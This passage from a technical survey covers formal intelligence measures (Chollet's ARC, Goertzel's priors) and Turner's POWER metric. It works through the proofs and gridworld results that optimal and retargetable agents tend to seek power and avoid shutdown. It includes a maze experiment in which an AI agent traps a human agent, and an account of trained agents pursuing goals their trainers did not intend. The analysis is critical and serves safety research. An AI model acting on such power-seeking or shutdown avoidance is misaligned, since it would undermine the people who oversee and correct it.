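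The procedure makes the difficulty of a test depend on agents whose ability an earlier test has already rated. Chess ratings work this way too, and they rank players well because a stronger player usually beats everyone a weaker player beats. This is not true in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first population plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An agent that always plays paper averages 0.4 and is certified, while one that always plays scissors averages −0.4 and comes last. When certified agents fill the next test, they all play paper, and the scissors agent wins every game. The result also depends on the first population. If it had favoured scissors, the examiner would have certified rock.

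Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recognise a milder version of this, in which a very intelligent agent does worse than a less intelligent one at a low degree. They expect that it could recover at a higher degree and reach its proper place, but the procedure assumes that such a place exists. They propose to start with environments that contain no other agents, so the first certificates would come from the kind of test whose weighting they set out to replace.

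Ordinary psychometrics is similarly circular, since a hard item is one that able people fail and able people are those who pass hard items. Statistical models estimate difficulty and ability together, but the resulting scale is specific to the population that supplied the answers. When the agents are evolved, the test also produces the population used to set the scale.

In 2012, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo ran small experiments with simple learners, putting Q-learning and two related methods, SARSA and QV-learning, into competitive and cooperative versions of the test. They were more interested in how much the presence of other agents changes a score than in which method was best, because they needed this information to approximate the Darwin-Wallace distribution. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* varied how intelligent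 the other agents were, again using learning algorithms for both the examinees and the other agents. Such experiments can show that a score depends on which other agents are present, but deciding which agents a general test should include requires a view about which social environments matter.

### Weights chosen for a purpose

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, makes the choice of weighting an explicit part of the definition. His measure, pragmatic general intelligence, averages an agent's success at achieving goals in environments, using one prior over environments and another over goals. Legg and Hutter's sum runs over environments alone. In Goertzel's measure, one prior can specify that an agent will spend its time in a kitchen, and the other can specify how much cooking matters compared with cleaning.

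The measure leaves both priors open, so two people who choose different priors may rank the same agents differently without either being wrong. This is useful for comparing systems for a known use, but it does not provide a single scale for all agents. Goertzel also proposes a measure of how general a system is, because a specialist can score higher than a generalist under a narrow enough prior.

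A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, adjusts for the computing resources an agent uses, which Legg and Hutter had deliberately left out of their measure. Simply dividing the score by the amount of computing could rank an agent that does almost nothing above a far more capable one. An agent that scored 0.9 with 100 units would get 0.009, while one that scored 0.1 with a single unit would get 0.1.

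Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposes a middle course between priors that are too mathematically general and priors that are too human-specific. His Embodied Communication Prior still favours simple goals and environments, but it counts something as simple if agents with bodies can easily communicate it to each other. "Bring me that cup" is then a simple goal because the speaker can point, although a program that specified cups, hands and kitchens from scratch would be enormous. This plausibly connects the weights with everyday life, but it also makes them depend on which bodies and which community one has in mind, so they are partly tied to humans again.

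### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and practice

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the examiner should accept the human element and control it. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill at any fixed set of tasks, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. On his definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving aside the average over possible training histories and the required level of skill, each task contributes

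task weight × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the solution goes beyond what the system met in training. Priors are what the system already knew about the task, and experience is the relevant information it received during training. Suppose two systems master the same task, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.2 units of experience and the second 0.5, their ratios of generalisation difficulty to priors plus experience are 2 and 1, although their final skill is the same.

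Prior knowledge plays a different role in Chollet's account than in a universal prior or in Hernández-Orallo's account of difficulty. An animal born able to recognise the larger pile of food gets little credit for it, because evolution supplied the solution. Chollet infers that comparisons are fair only between systems with similar priors, so a test that uses people as the standard should assume only what people start with. He takes his list of these priors from developmental psychology: objects and how they move, agents that have goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

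François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a test made of coloured-grid puzzles. The examinee sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much.

Someone must still choose the formula's range of tasks and the weight of each task. Chollet accepts this because he thinks intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, and he cites the no-free-lunch theorems in support. His formal quantities also use the lengths of shortest programs, so they are uncomputable and depend on a reference machine. ARC avoids computing them and scores only the number of puzzles solved. Its designers control for priors and experience through their choice of puzzles, but this control weakens if a developer trains a system on thousands of similar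 ones.

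## Turner's POWER, the average optimal value of a state

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state if it always acted optimally, averaged over many goals it might have. It scores the state, whereas universal intelligence and the tests derived from it score the agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to examine the claim that highly intelligent artificial agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. The capitals distinguish the formal quantity from the everyday word.

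Turner's definition of POWER starts from the dispositional view in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals. A person who is tied up has little power because they cannot achieve most goals. Turning this idea into a number requires a measure of how well a state serves a single goal and a set of goals to average over.

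### Building the definition

In a Markov decision process, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for a reward function R collects, starting from state s. Averaging it over a distribution D of reward functions gives the state's average optimal value. This is a goal-averaged score for a state instead of an agent, with the best attainable value as the measure of success.

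One fault of the average optimal value as a measure of power is that it includes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't influence. Suppose γ = 0.5 and compare two states. The first gives a reward of 1 and then leads, whatever the agent does, to a state that gives 0 forever. The second gives 0 but lets the agent choose between two states and stay there forever, where the rewards of those two states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average optimal value is 1 for the first state and 2/3 for the second, although only the second offers any choice. Subtracting the reward of the present state leaves 0 and 2/3.

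The other fault is that the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A place where the agent must stay forever, with an average reward of 1/2, has an average optimal value of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. The rewards still to come carry weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so Turner and colleagues divide by that sum:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. The weights now add up to 1, with 1 − γ on the next step, (1 − γ)γ on the one after, and so on, so POWER is an average reward per step, starting from the next step. Multiplying by 1 − γ alone would also keep the total finite, but every state's score would shrink towards 0 for short-sighted agents, even where nothing ever changes.

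POWER varies continuously with γ, so it also has a value at γ = 0, where only the next state's reward counts, and at γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have higher POWER on average. This definition only compares actions, so it sets no absolute level at which an agent begins to seek power.

### A worked example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small diagram of states and arrows, to which this report adds place names for clarity. The agent can end up in a vault, which has no exit. It can instead reach a cabin, where it may stay or step out into a yard, but from the yard it must go straight back to the cabin. Or it can reach a bedroom next to a kitchen, and it may stay in either room or walk between them. Each place has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They call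 this the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least about the rewards within that range.

An agent in the vault has no choices and collects the vault's reward at every step. That reward is drawn uniformly and averages 1/2, so the vault's POWER is 1/2.

From the bedroom, the best plan is to settle in whichever room has the higher reward. POWER subtracts the bedroom's reward at the start, so moving to the kitchen carries no penalty, and POWER is the average of the larger of two uniform draws. The larger draw is below x only if both are, which has probability x², so it exceeds x with probability 1 − x². Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives the average, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. With n draws, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1).

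The cabin lies in between. Let x be its reward and y the yard's. Staying earns x at every step. Going back and forth earns y, x, y, x and so on, and after discounting the yard has a share of 1/(1 + γ) and the cabin a share of γ/(1 + γ). Going back and forth is better exactly when y is larger than x, so in both cases the best attainable value is

(max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ)

The average of max(x, y) is 2/3 and the average of x is 1/2, so the POWER of the cabin is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.588 at γ = 0.9. POWER is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent, which cares only about the next step, when it can be in either place. It falls to 7/12, about 0.583, for a very far-sighted agent, because the agent can collect a good yard's reward only half the time.

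POWER is at most the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward in the environment. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. With nine states and independent uniform rewards, the limit is 9/10. The limit depends on the reward distribution, so a POWER of 0.6 cannot be interpreted without knowing that distribution.

If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. So for a far-sighted agent, only moves that are hard to reverse can change POWER by much.

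### How the goals decide the ranking

With independent uniform rewards, the bedroom ranks above the cabin and the cabin above the vault for every γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues point out that other distributions reverse this ranking. If the only goal is to be in the vault, the vault has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the other two places have 0. The table gives the three scores at γ = 0.9 under several distributions.

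| Distribution of rewards | Vault | Cabin | Bedroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent and uniform | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 1 in the vault, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in the cabin, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in the bedroom, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% vault only, 80% independent and uniform | 0.6 | 0.470 | 0.533 |
| Uniform, but bedroom and kitchen always equal | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.5 |

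The fifth row shows that putting a small weight on one goal can change which state has more POWER. A state's POWER under a mixture of two goal distributions is the average of its POWERs under each, weighted in the same proportions, so the effect of adding any goal is easy to calculate. The vault has more POWER than the bedroom when the single goal "be in the vault" has more than 1/7 of the weight. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of mixing to change the ranking of agents under universal intelligence, though they had to give the environment they added most of the weight.

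In the last row, each reward is still uniform between 0 and 1 on its own, but the bedroom and the kitchen always have the same reward, so a choice between them is worth no more than having one. If the two rewards are equal with probability p and independent otherwise, the bedroom's POWER is 2/3 − p/6, which drops below the cabin's when p exceeds about 0.47. Negative correlation can raise POWER. If the kitchen's reward is 1 − x whenever the bedroom's is x, the larger of the two averages 3/4.

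Some reward distributions give the vault more POWER than the bedroom, so Turner and colleagues ask in what sense the vault has less. They count how many rearrangements of the rewards among the states agree with a ranking. This supports a claim about most distributions, but POWER itself still depends on the distribution.

### How finely to describe the states

Specifying independent rewards for each state requires deciding what counts as a state. If a passage leads only to the vault, and the vault is a single state, the passage has a POWER of 1/2. But suppose the vault has three corners and the agent can settle in any of them. If the description lists the corners as separate states with independent uniform rewards, the passage's POWER rises to 3/4, above the bedroom's 2/3, even though the building hasn't changed. The same problem arose with the button that pays in coins, tokens or vouchers,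 where equal weights favoured the outcome that was listed three times.

The finer description causes no problem if all three corners always have the same reward. The problem comes from assuming independent rewards again at each level of detail, which amounts to assuming that the agent's goals depend as much on which corner it is in as on which building.

In an extreme case, every state has the same POWER. Suppose that the same two buttons are available everywhere, that the state includes a complete record of the buttons pressed so far, and that rewards are independent and uniform. No state can occur twice, because each press makes the record longer. Even in the vault, the two buttons lead to different new states, each with its own reward, because the records differ. Every state is therefore followed by the same endlessly branching tree of possible states, so the vault has the same POWER as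 the bedroom. At γ = 0, for example, POWER is 2/3 everywhere.

An actual program's inputs and the commands it can send seem to settle its states, actions and transition probabilities, so nobody is free to add corners or records at will. But they don't settle the distribution over goals. A program may well have access to a log of its own actions, yet it would be odd to suppose that most of the goals anyone might give it concern the log's exact contents. If the rewards depend only on the place and not on the record, the original ranking returns.

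### Discounting and the maps of a maze

The discount rate does not affect the order of vault, cabin and bedroom, but it can reverse other comparisons. Suppose a lobby has three doors, each leading to a different corridor, and all three corridors end in the vault. The agent can pick the best corridor for one step and then has no further choice. The POWER of the lobby is (1 − γ) · 3/4 + γ · 1/2, or 0.75 − 0.25γ, which exceeds the bedroom's 2/3 only if γ is below 1/3. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.525, which is lower than the cabin's.

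Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, saw the same effect when he computed POWER on gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time or stays where it is. All his maps use independent uniform rewards. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. In a maze with γ = 0.01, junctions have the most POWER, corridors have less and dead ends have the least, and squares of the same type have roughly equal POWER. This is because an agent that cares only about the next step has a POWER of about n/(n + 1), where n is the number of squares it can be on next, including its current one. That gives about 4/5 at a junction with three exits, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end.

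With γ = 0.99, POWER concentrates in a few squares near the middle of the maze. One junction is at least ten steps from the far corner, and another is within seven steps of every square. The two have about the same POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the more central one has more for the far-sighted agent. Harris found a similar shift on an irregular grid of 220 squares.

He also states that a state's POWER always rises with the planning horizon. This is true in his mazes, because the agent can stay in any square and so loses nothing by looking further ahead. It is not true in general. For example, the cabin's POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because the agent cannot stay in the yard.

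The maps agree well with most people's intuitions about where to stand in a maze before knowing the destination. They don't test the choice of distribution, though. If most goals were at the ends of corridors, the junctions' advantage in POWER would be smaller.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents will tend to go where POWER is high. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can go north or north-east, and rewards are independent and uniform. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the state to the north approaches 3/4, and that of the state to the north-east approaches 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of the reward functions, and going north-east for 2/3.

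Here is a layout that produces these numbers. North leads to a hall, where the agent can stay forever or go on to a landing. North-east leads straight to the landing. From the landing the agent can enter one of two rooms and settle there, but it can't return to the hall. An agent in the hall has three places to settle, so its POWER is 3/4. An agent on the landing has two, so its POWER is 2/3.

The hall is the best of the three places for a third of the reward functions, and going north is optimal only for those. For the rest, one of the rooms is best, and going through the hall wastes a step. The loss from that step shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, but the direct route is still better, so going north-east is optimal. The hall's higher POWER comes entirely from the third of reward functions for which the hall is best. For these, an agent that goes to the landing instead loses 1/4 of reward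 on average. Averaged over all reward functions, the loss is 1/12, which is the difference between the hall's POWER of 3/4 and the landing's 2/3.

POWER is a mean, so a large advantage on a few goals can outweigh a small disadvantage on many. The share of goals for which an action is optimal counts each goal once, however much reward is at stake. Turner and colleagues compare that share to a median. POWER is the better guide for someone who doesn't yet know their goal and wants the highest expected reward, while the share is better for predicting what agents with randomly chosen goals will do. Like any average of rewards, POWER also depends on the units used for each goal's rewards, but the share does not.

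Agents that know their goal have to leave high-POWER states eventually. A reader asked Harris why one should average over goals at all, when a superhumanly capable machine that could only ever make paperclips would still strike most people as powerful. Harris replied that such a machine would probably first move to states that are useful for many goals and then spend the POWER it had gathered, closing off one option after another, until none was left. He suggested plotting an agent's POWER along its path to see whether it rises and then falls. (He describes the final POWER as zero, but a state with no way out still scores 1/2 under his distribution.)

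The same reader objected that a person can only lose options over a lifetime, so a baby would have more power than an adult. Harris accepted this reasoning, which holds because POWER is calculated as if everyone follows the best possible policy, and the baby could grow up to do whatever the adult can do. Turner and colleagues are aware of the problem. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that people have the power to win the lottery, so they also define a version of POWER for agents with suboptimal policies.

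### POWER among several agents

When other agents are present, the best value an agent can attain depends on what they do. Assuming that everyone plays optimally often does not determine this value, because games often have several equilibria that differ in what each player gets, and the definition would give no way to choose among them. Researchers have dealt with this by fixing the other agents' behaviour in some way.

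In a project that Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos defined POWER for games in which all players act at the same time. Each player draws a goal at random, and everyone knows the distribution of goals but not the other players' actual goals. Given a fixed strategy for every player, a player's POWER is the reward of the best action against the others' strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

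His theorem covers games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same constant, so one player can gain only if others lose. The players' POWERs add up to at least that constant, and to exactly that constant only in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is already the best reply to the others'. A player's POWER is at least the reward the player actually gets, because the best reply does at least as well as the strategy in use. Since those rewards add up to the constant, the POWERs can't add up to less.

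In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the constant is 0. If both players choose at random, neither can average more than 0, so the sum of their POWER is 0. If one always plays rock and the other always paper, each has a reply that wins every time, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. Similarly, in a chess game between two beginners, both have the power to win. As players improve, they stop leaving openings for each other and the sum falls. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity.

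The theorem applies only when the players are in complete conflict. When all players instead have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspected that each would have as much POWER as if the others did what that player wanted. This holds only if the players have found the best outcome. Suppose two drivers get 1 each if both keep left and 2 each if both keep right. If both keep left, each has a POWER of 1, because changing sides alone causes a crash. Each would have a POWER of 2 if the other driver did what they wanted.

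Turner later added a note at the top of Stavrianos's article, warning that reward functions do not specify a trained system's goals, because rewards shape a system during training and need not become something it aims at. This warning applies to predictions about trained systems and doesn't affect the theorem, which uses rewards only to represent what each player prefers.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) computed POWER for two agents that move around a maze. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI that learns much faster. For each of many reward functions, H learns the best policy without having to adapt to A. H's policies are then frozen, and A learns the best response to each of them for each of its own reward functions, which gives A the advantage from the start. A's POWER is the average value it earns with these responses. H's POWER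 is the average value that its frozen policies earn in A's presence, rather than the best H could do.

The maze has 31 squares, so the two agents have 961 combinations of positions. Their goals are statistically independent. With γ = 0.1, H has a POWER of 0.680 when A stands next to it in a corridor, and 0.653 when A is at a junction and H is in the same place as before. H is therefore better off when A has fewer options. In a second version of the maze, the agents may not occupy the same square, so A blocks H's way when it stands next to H. The order then reverses, and H's POWER is 0.640 with A in the corridor and 0.651 with A at the junction.

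To summarise each version, Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWERs over all combinations of positions.

| | Agents may share a square | Agents may not share a square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four figures are negative, so positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated. The ban on sharing squares weakens this effect among short-sighted agents, because both lose POWER when they stand side by side and so prefer to stay apart. Among far-sighted agents, the ban strengthens the effect. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and A has its highest POWER where it can trap H inside. Harris and simonsdsuo mention that signs of this appeared quite abruptly once γ exceeded about 0.9, though they did not publish the data.

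The reader also asked Harris about a car buyer who publicly vows never to pay more than $5,000. The vow gives up options but may win a better price. Harris answered that A faces a choice of this kind in the trap, since it has to stand still at the mouth of the corridor to keep H in. In his maps, A values being able to block the corridor but values its own freedom of movement more. The definition of POWER can handle the buyer's vow as long as the seller's reaction is part of the environment. POWER measures how much value the agent can get rather than how many options it has, so a vow that lowers the price can raise the buyer's POWER.

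Harris regards the results as direct evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive or acquiring resources. But the figures also depend on the distribution of goals. If the agents always had identical rewards, for example, their POWERs would be equal in every position and the correlation would be 1.

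Independence doesn't guarantee a negative correlation either. In these experiments each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so A's movements change what H gets even when the two can pass through each other. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share squares, H's POWER would depend only on H's square and A's only on A's square, and the correlation over all 961 combinations would be exactly 0. The −0.54 and −0.32 in the first column therefore come from goals that concern the other agent's position. It is reasonable to assume that agents sharing their surroundings have such goals, but the negative correlations depend on that assumption.

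## Symmetry and retargetability arguments about most goals

A state's POWER is the normalised average of the best value attainable from it. This average depends on the distribution of goals, so no interesting ranking by POWER holds under every distribution. Turner and colleagues therefore take any distribution, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each state.

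### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A permutation rearranges rewards among states. For example, one permutation swaps the rewards of the cabin and the bedroom. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can turn it into. If a goal gives 1 in the vault and 0 elsewhere, its orbit contains every goal that gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of distributions produced by applying each permutation to every reward function in the original distribution.

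Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues say that f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" distributions if, for every distribution D,

number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) ≥ number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)

They compare this to an election in which each member of the orbit has one vote and those for which there is no difference abstain. The inequality must hold inside every orbit, so there is no need to weight the orbits against each other.

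Suppose a path on the left of a fork ends in a room with no exit, and a path on the right leads to a choice of three such rooms. With γ = 1, only the place where the agent ends up matters. Put a reward of 1 in one room and 0 everywhere else. Going left is optimal if the reward is in the left-hand room, and going right is optimal in the other three cases. (Putting the reward on the fork or on a path produces a tie, because the agent doesn't stay there.)

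The right side is also favored under other patterns of rewards. If the four rooms give 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to arrange the rewards, and the highest is on the left in 6 and on the right in 18. If two rooms give 1 and two give 0, there are six arrangements. In three of them each side has a 1, so the agent is indifferent, and in the other three both 1s are on the right.

But the count, like POWER, depends on how finely the rooms are described. If the left-hand room is listed as four separate corners, the count becomes four to three in favor of going left.

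When rewards are independent and all states draw them from the same distribution, shuffling the rewards among states leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so an inequality that holds for most distributions in the orbit must hold for this one. This applies, for example, to the order of the bedroom, cabin and vault under independent uniform rewards. Replacing the uniform distribution with another that all states share could create ties in this order but could not reverse any of it.

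### Why a state with more options cannot lose the vote

Turner and colleagues represent each option by the agent's discounted number of visits to each state. An agent in the cabin can stay there or go back and forth to the yard. An agent in the bedroom can stay there, go back and forth to the kitchen, or move to the kitchen and stay there. Swapping the cabin with the bedroom and the yard with the kitchen turns the cabin's two options into two of the bedroom's, so the bedroom's options contain a copy of the cabin's.

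Suppose that some distribution D gives the cabin more POWER than the bedroom, and let D′ be the distribution after the swap. The bedroom under D′ offers everything that the cabin offers under D, with the same rewards attached, so it has at least as much POWER. Swapping twice restores the original, so the bedroom under D also has at least as much POWER as the cabin under D′. Together these give

bedroom under D′ ≥ cabin under D > bedroom under D ≥ cabin under D′

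D′ therefore favours the bedroom. Every distribution that favours the cabin has a partner like this, and no two share one, because undoing the swap recovers the original. So in every orbit and for every γ, at least as many distributions favour the bedroom as favour the cabin. The same proof works for any two states if a swap of this kind puts a copy of one state's options among the other's. The copy can leave out options that are never the single best choice for any goal.

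The vote can be a tie. If only one place gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the cabin gets the vote when that place is the cabin or the yard, and the bedroom gets it when it is the bedroom or the kitchen, so each gets two votes. In other orbits, the bedroom's extra option decides the vote. Suppose every place gives 1 except one, which gives 0. If the cabin gives 0, an agent there can collect a reward only at every other step, so at γ = 0.9 the cabin's POWER is about 0.53 and the bedroom's is 1. If any other place gives 0, both have a POWER of 1, so the bedroom wins by one vote to none.

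These results compare two states at a time, and Turner and colleagues warn that the majorities for different pairs need not consist of the same distributions. For example, among the five goals that put a single reward of 1 in the vault, cabin, yard, bedroom or kitchen, the cabin has at least as much POWER as the vault for four, and the bedroom has at least as much as the cabin for three. Both comparisons hold for only two goals, those with the reward in the bedroom or the kitchen.

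### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues' result on preserving options covers two actions, a and a′, in the same state, where the options after a contain a copy of those after a′. If the agent can't return to its present state after a′, then for most distributions a leads to at least as much POWER as a′. If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them or an equivalent action, then for most distributions a is also at least as likely to be optimal. Both statements hold for every γ. For example, they suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because doing so removes options.

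The condition is hard to meet because the copy has to match step by step. The hall and the landing do not meet it, because it takes one more step to reach the two rooms beyond the landing by going through the hall.

At γ = 1 the length of the route no longer matters, and weaker conditions are enough. Turner and colleagues describe the agent's long-run behaviour by its recurrent state distribution, the share of time it eventually spends in each state. If the agent stays in the vault, the vault's share is 1. If it goes back and forth between the cabin and the yard, each has a share of one half.

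Their theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns, both available from the agent's present state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and no state in either set may occur in an outside pattern that is uniquely best for some goal. Under these conditions, for most distributions, an agent that maximises its average reward is at least as likely to find its best pattern in the larger set as in the smaller one. The second condition is there because the proof exchanges rewards between the two sets, and if an outside pattern shared one of their states, the exchange could make that pattern the best.

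It follows that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever, as long as another such state is available. They may still pass through it, just as a robot that tends not to idle in the centre of a room can cross the centre on its way elsewhere. But no agent can leave a terminal state, so an agent that enters one ends up there. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown if the model represents it as a terminal state.

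"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, treating the "game over" screen as a terminal state that shows the final configuration. In the example position, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going in other directions. For most distributions over reward functions, going left is therefore no more likely to be optimal than avoiding the ghost, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's score. The agent doesn't have to value survival for this to hold, because many of the outcomes that require it to live a little longer are themselves "game over" screens with a different final configuration.

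The theorem covers only γ = 1. POWER is continuous in γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves open whether the probability that an action is optimal can be extended in the same way.

### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of choosing an outcome from a set A or a set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.

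In their simplest example, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 and 2 turns the only parameter that favours A into one that favours B, so the procedure is retargetable. Their counterexample is a procedure that always picks A, since no permutation can change its choice. A procedure that always picks B can't be redirected either, but it still satisfies the definition because it has no parameter that favours A.

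Retargetability through one permutation implies that, in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli get a stronger result with n permutations. Each must turn every parameter that favours A into an allowed parameter that favours B, and no two may produce the same parameter, or the proof would count it twice. Then, in every orbit, at least n parameters favour B for each one that favours A. In the example, swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives n = 5. The stronger result answers a question that Turner and colleagues had left open, whether a larger advantage in options guarantees a larger majority. If B contains 500 copies of A's options, at least 500 parameters favour B for each one that favours A.

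Turner and Tadepalli use a Pac-Man position with three outcomes (death, a cherry or an apple) to show how little the argument depends on optimality. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table shows the probability of choosing a fruit under several procedures, and each column covers two assignments. The Boltzmann procedure chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The satisficer chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

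| Decision procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random choice | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Under each of the first three procedures, a fruit is more likely than death in four of the six arrangements. The satisficer favours a fruit in two and is indifferent in the other four. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible avoids the ghost as often as one that tries to do as well as possible. The tendency comes from there being two fruits and one death, not from the agent's competence.

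Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for an agent that takes the best of a few randomly drawn options, and for a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options. They also prove it for every procedure that chooses based only on the expected utilities of the available options. In each case, B must contain n copies of A, and the swaps that produce the copies must leave the full set of available options unchanged.

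### The analysis of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects treasure among deadly traps and rewards are rare. At the start the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. For an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour one of the other four actions as favour "down". They prove the same ratio for an agent that estimates the rewards by trial and error and then takes the action with the highest estimate.

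Now suppose the agent dies unless it starts by going down. The count over first actions still favours the other four, but a count over later outcomes favours going down, because the agent has to survive to reach most of them. Which count applies depends on whether the parameters are assigned to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

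The next question is whether the agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. If the reward depends on the final screen, an optimal agent tends to leave, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. The guaranteed majority is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down.

A learning agent also has to discover what lies outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli use a reward function that gives a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet the agent holds at the end. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of these reward functions, so changing the four amounts cannot retarget it. Suppose a better learner can explore three more rooms and finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth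 more than the sword, so swapping their values makes it leave.

(The exchange is needed only if the learner sometimes misses its best option. When both items have positive value, a sword and a key are always worth more than a key alone, so a learner that reliably found the best result would leave under every such reward function.)

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable because they can find more of the outcomes that a reward function might favour. On this view, today's agents seem harmless partly because they cannot yet carry out the long plans needed to avoid shutdown. The analysis is a semi-formal argument about one game rather than an experiment, and extending it to real-world agents is the most speculative part of the paper.

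The size of the majority also depends on whether one shuffles the values of items or the rewards for individual screens. Four item values have at most 24 arrangements, while the screen rewards have astronomically many. Most shuffles of the screen rewards produce goals with no natural description in terms of keys and swords.

### Why the count is not a probability

The theorems give every member of an orbit equal weight. Igel and Toussaint identified the same kind of weighting in the no-free-lunch theorems, whose classes of shuffled problems are orbits. The count can be turned into a probability only if the weights are constant within each orbit, though different orbits can have different weights. At the fork, going right is optimal for three of the four rewards, but if the reward in the left-hand room has weight 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, going left is optimal with probability 0.7.

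People who build agents give goals very uneven weights, because they do not choose a goal by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that designers may still find it hard to specify a member of the orbit that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

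That may be true, but the theorems are little evidence for it. They show that goals of the wrong kind are numerous, not that a careful designer is likely to pick one. Nearly all possible keys fail to open a given door, but the owner still has one that works. Predicting that a system will have a goal of the wrong kind requires a separate argument that designers choose goals badly, or that training produces goals they did not choose.

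### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to supply the argument about training. They assume that a trained agent acquires a goal, modeled as a reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions during training were optimal.

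One example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set of goals consistent with the training rewards. When testers move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

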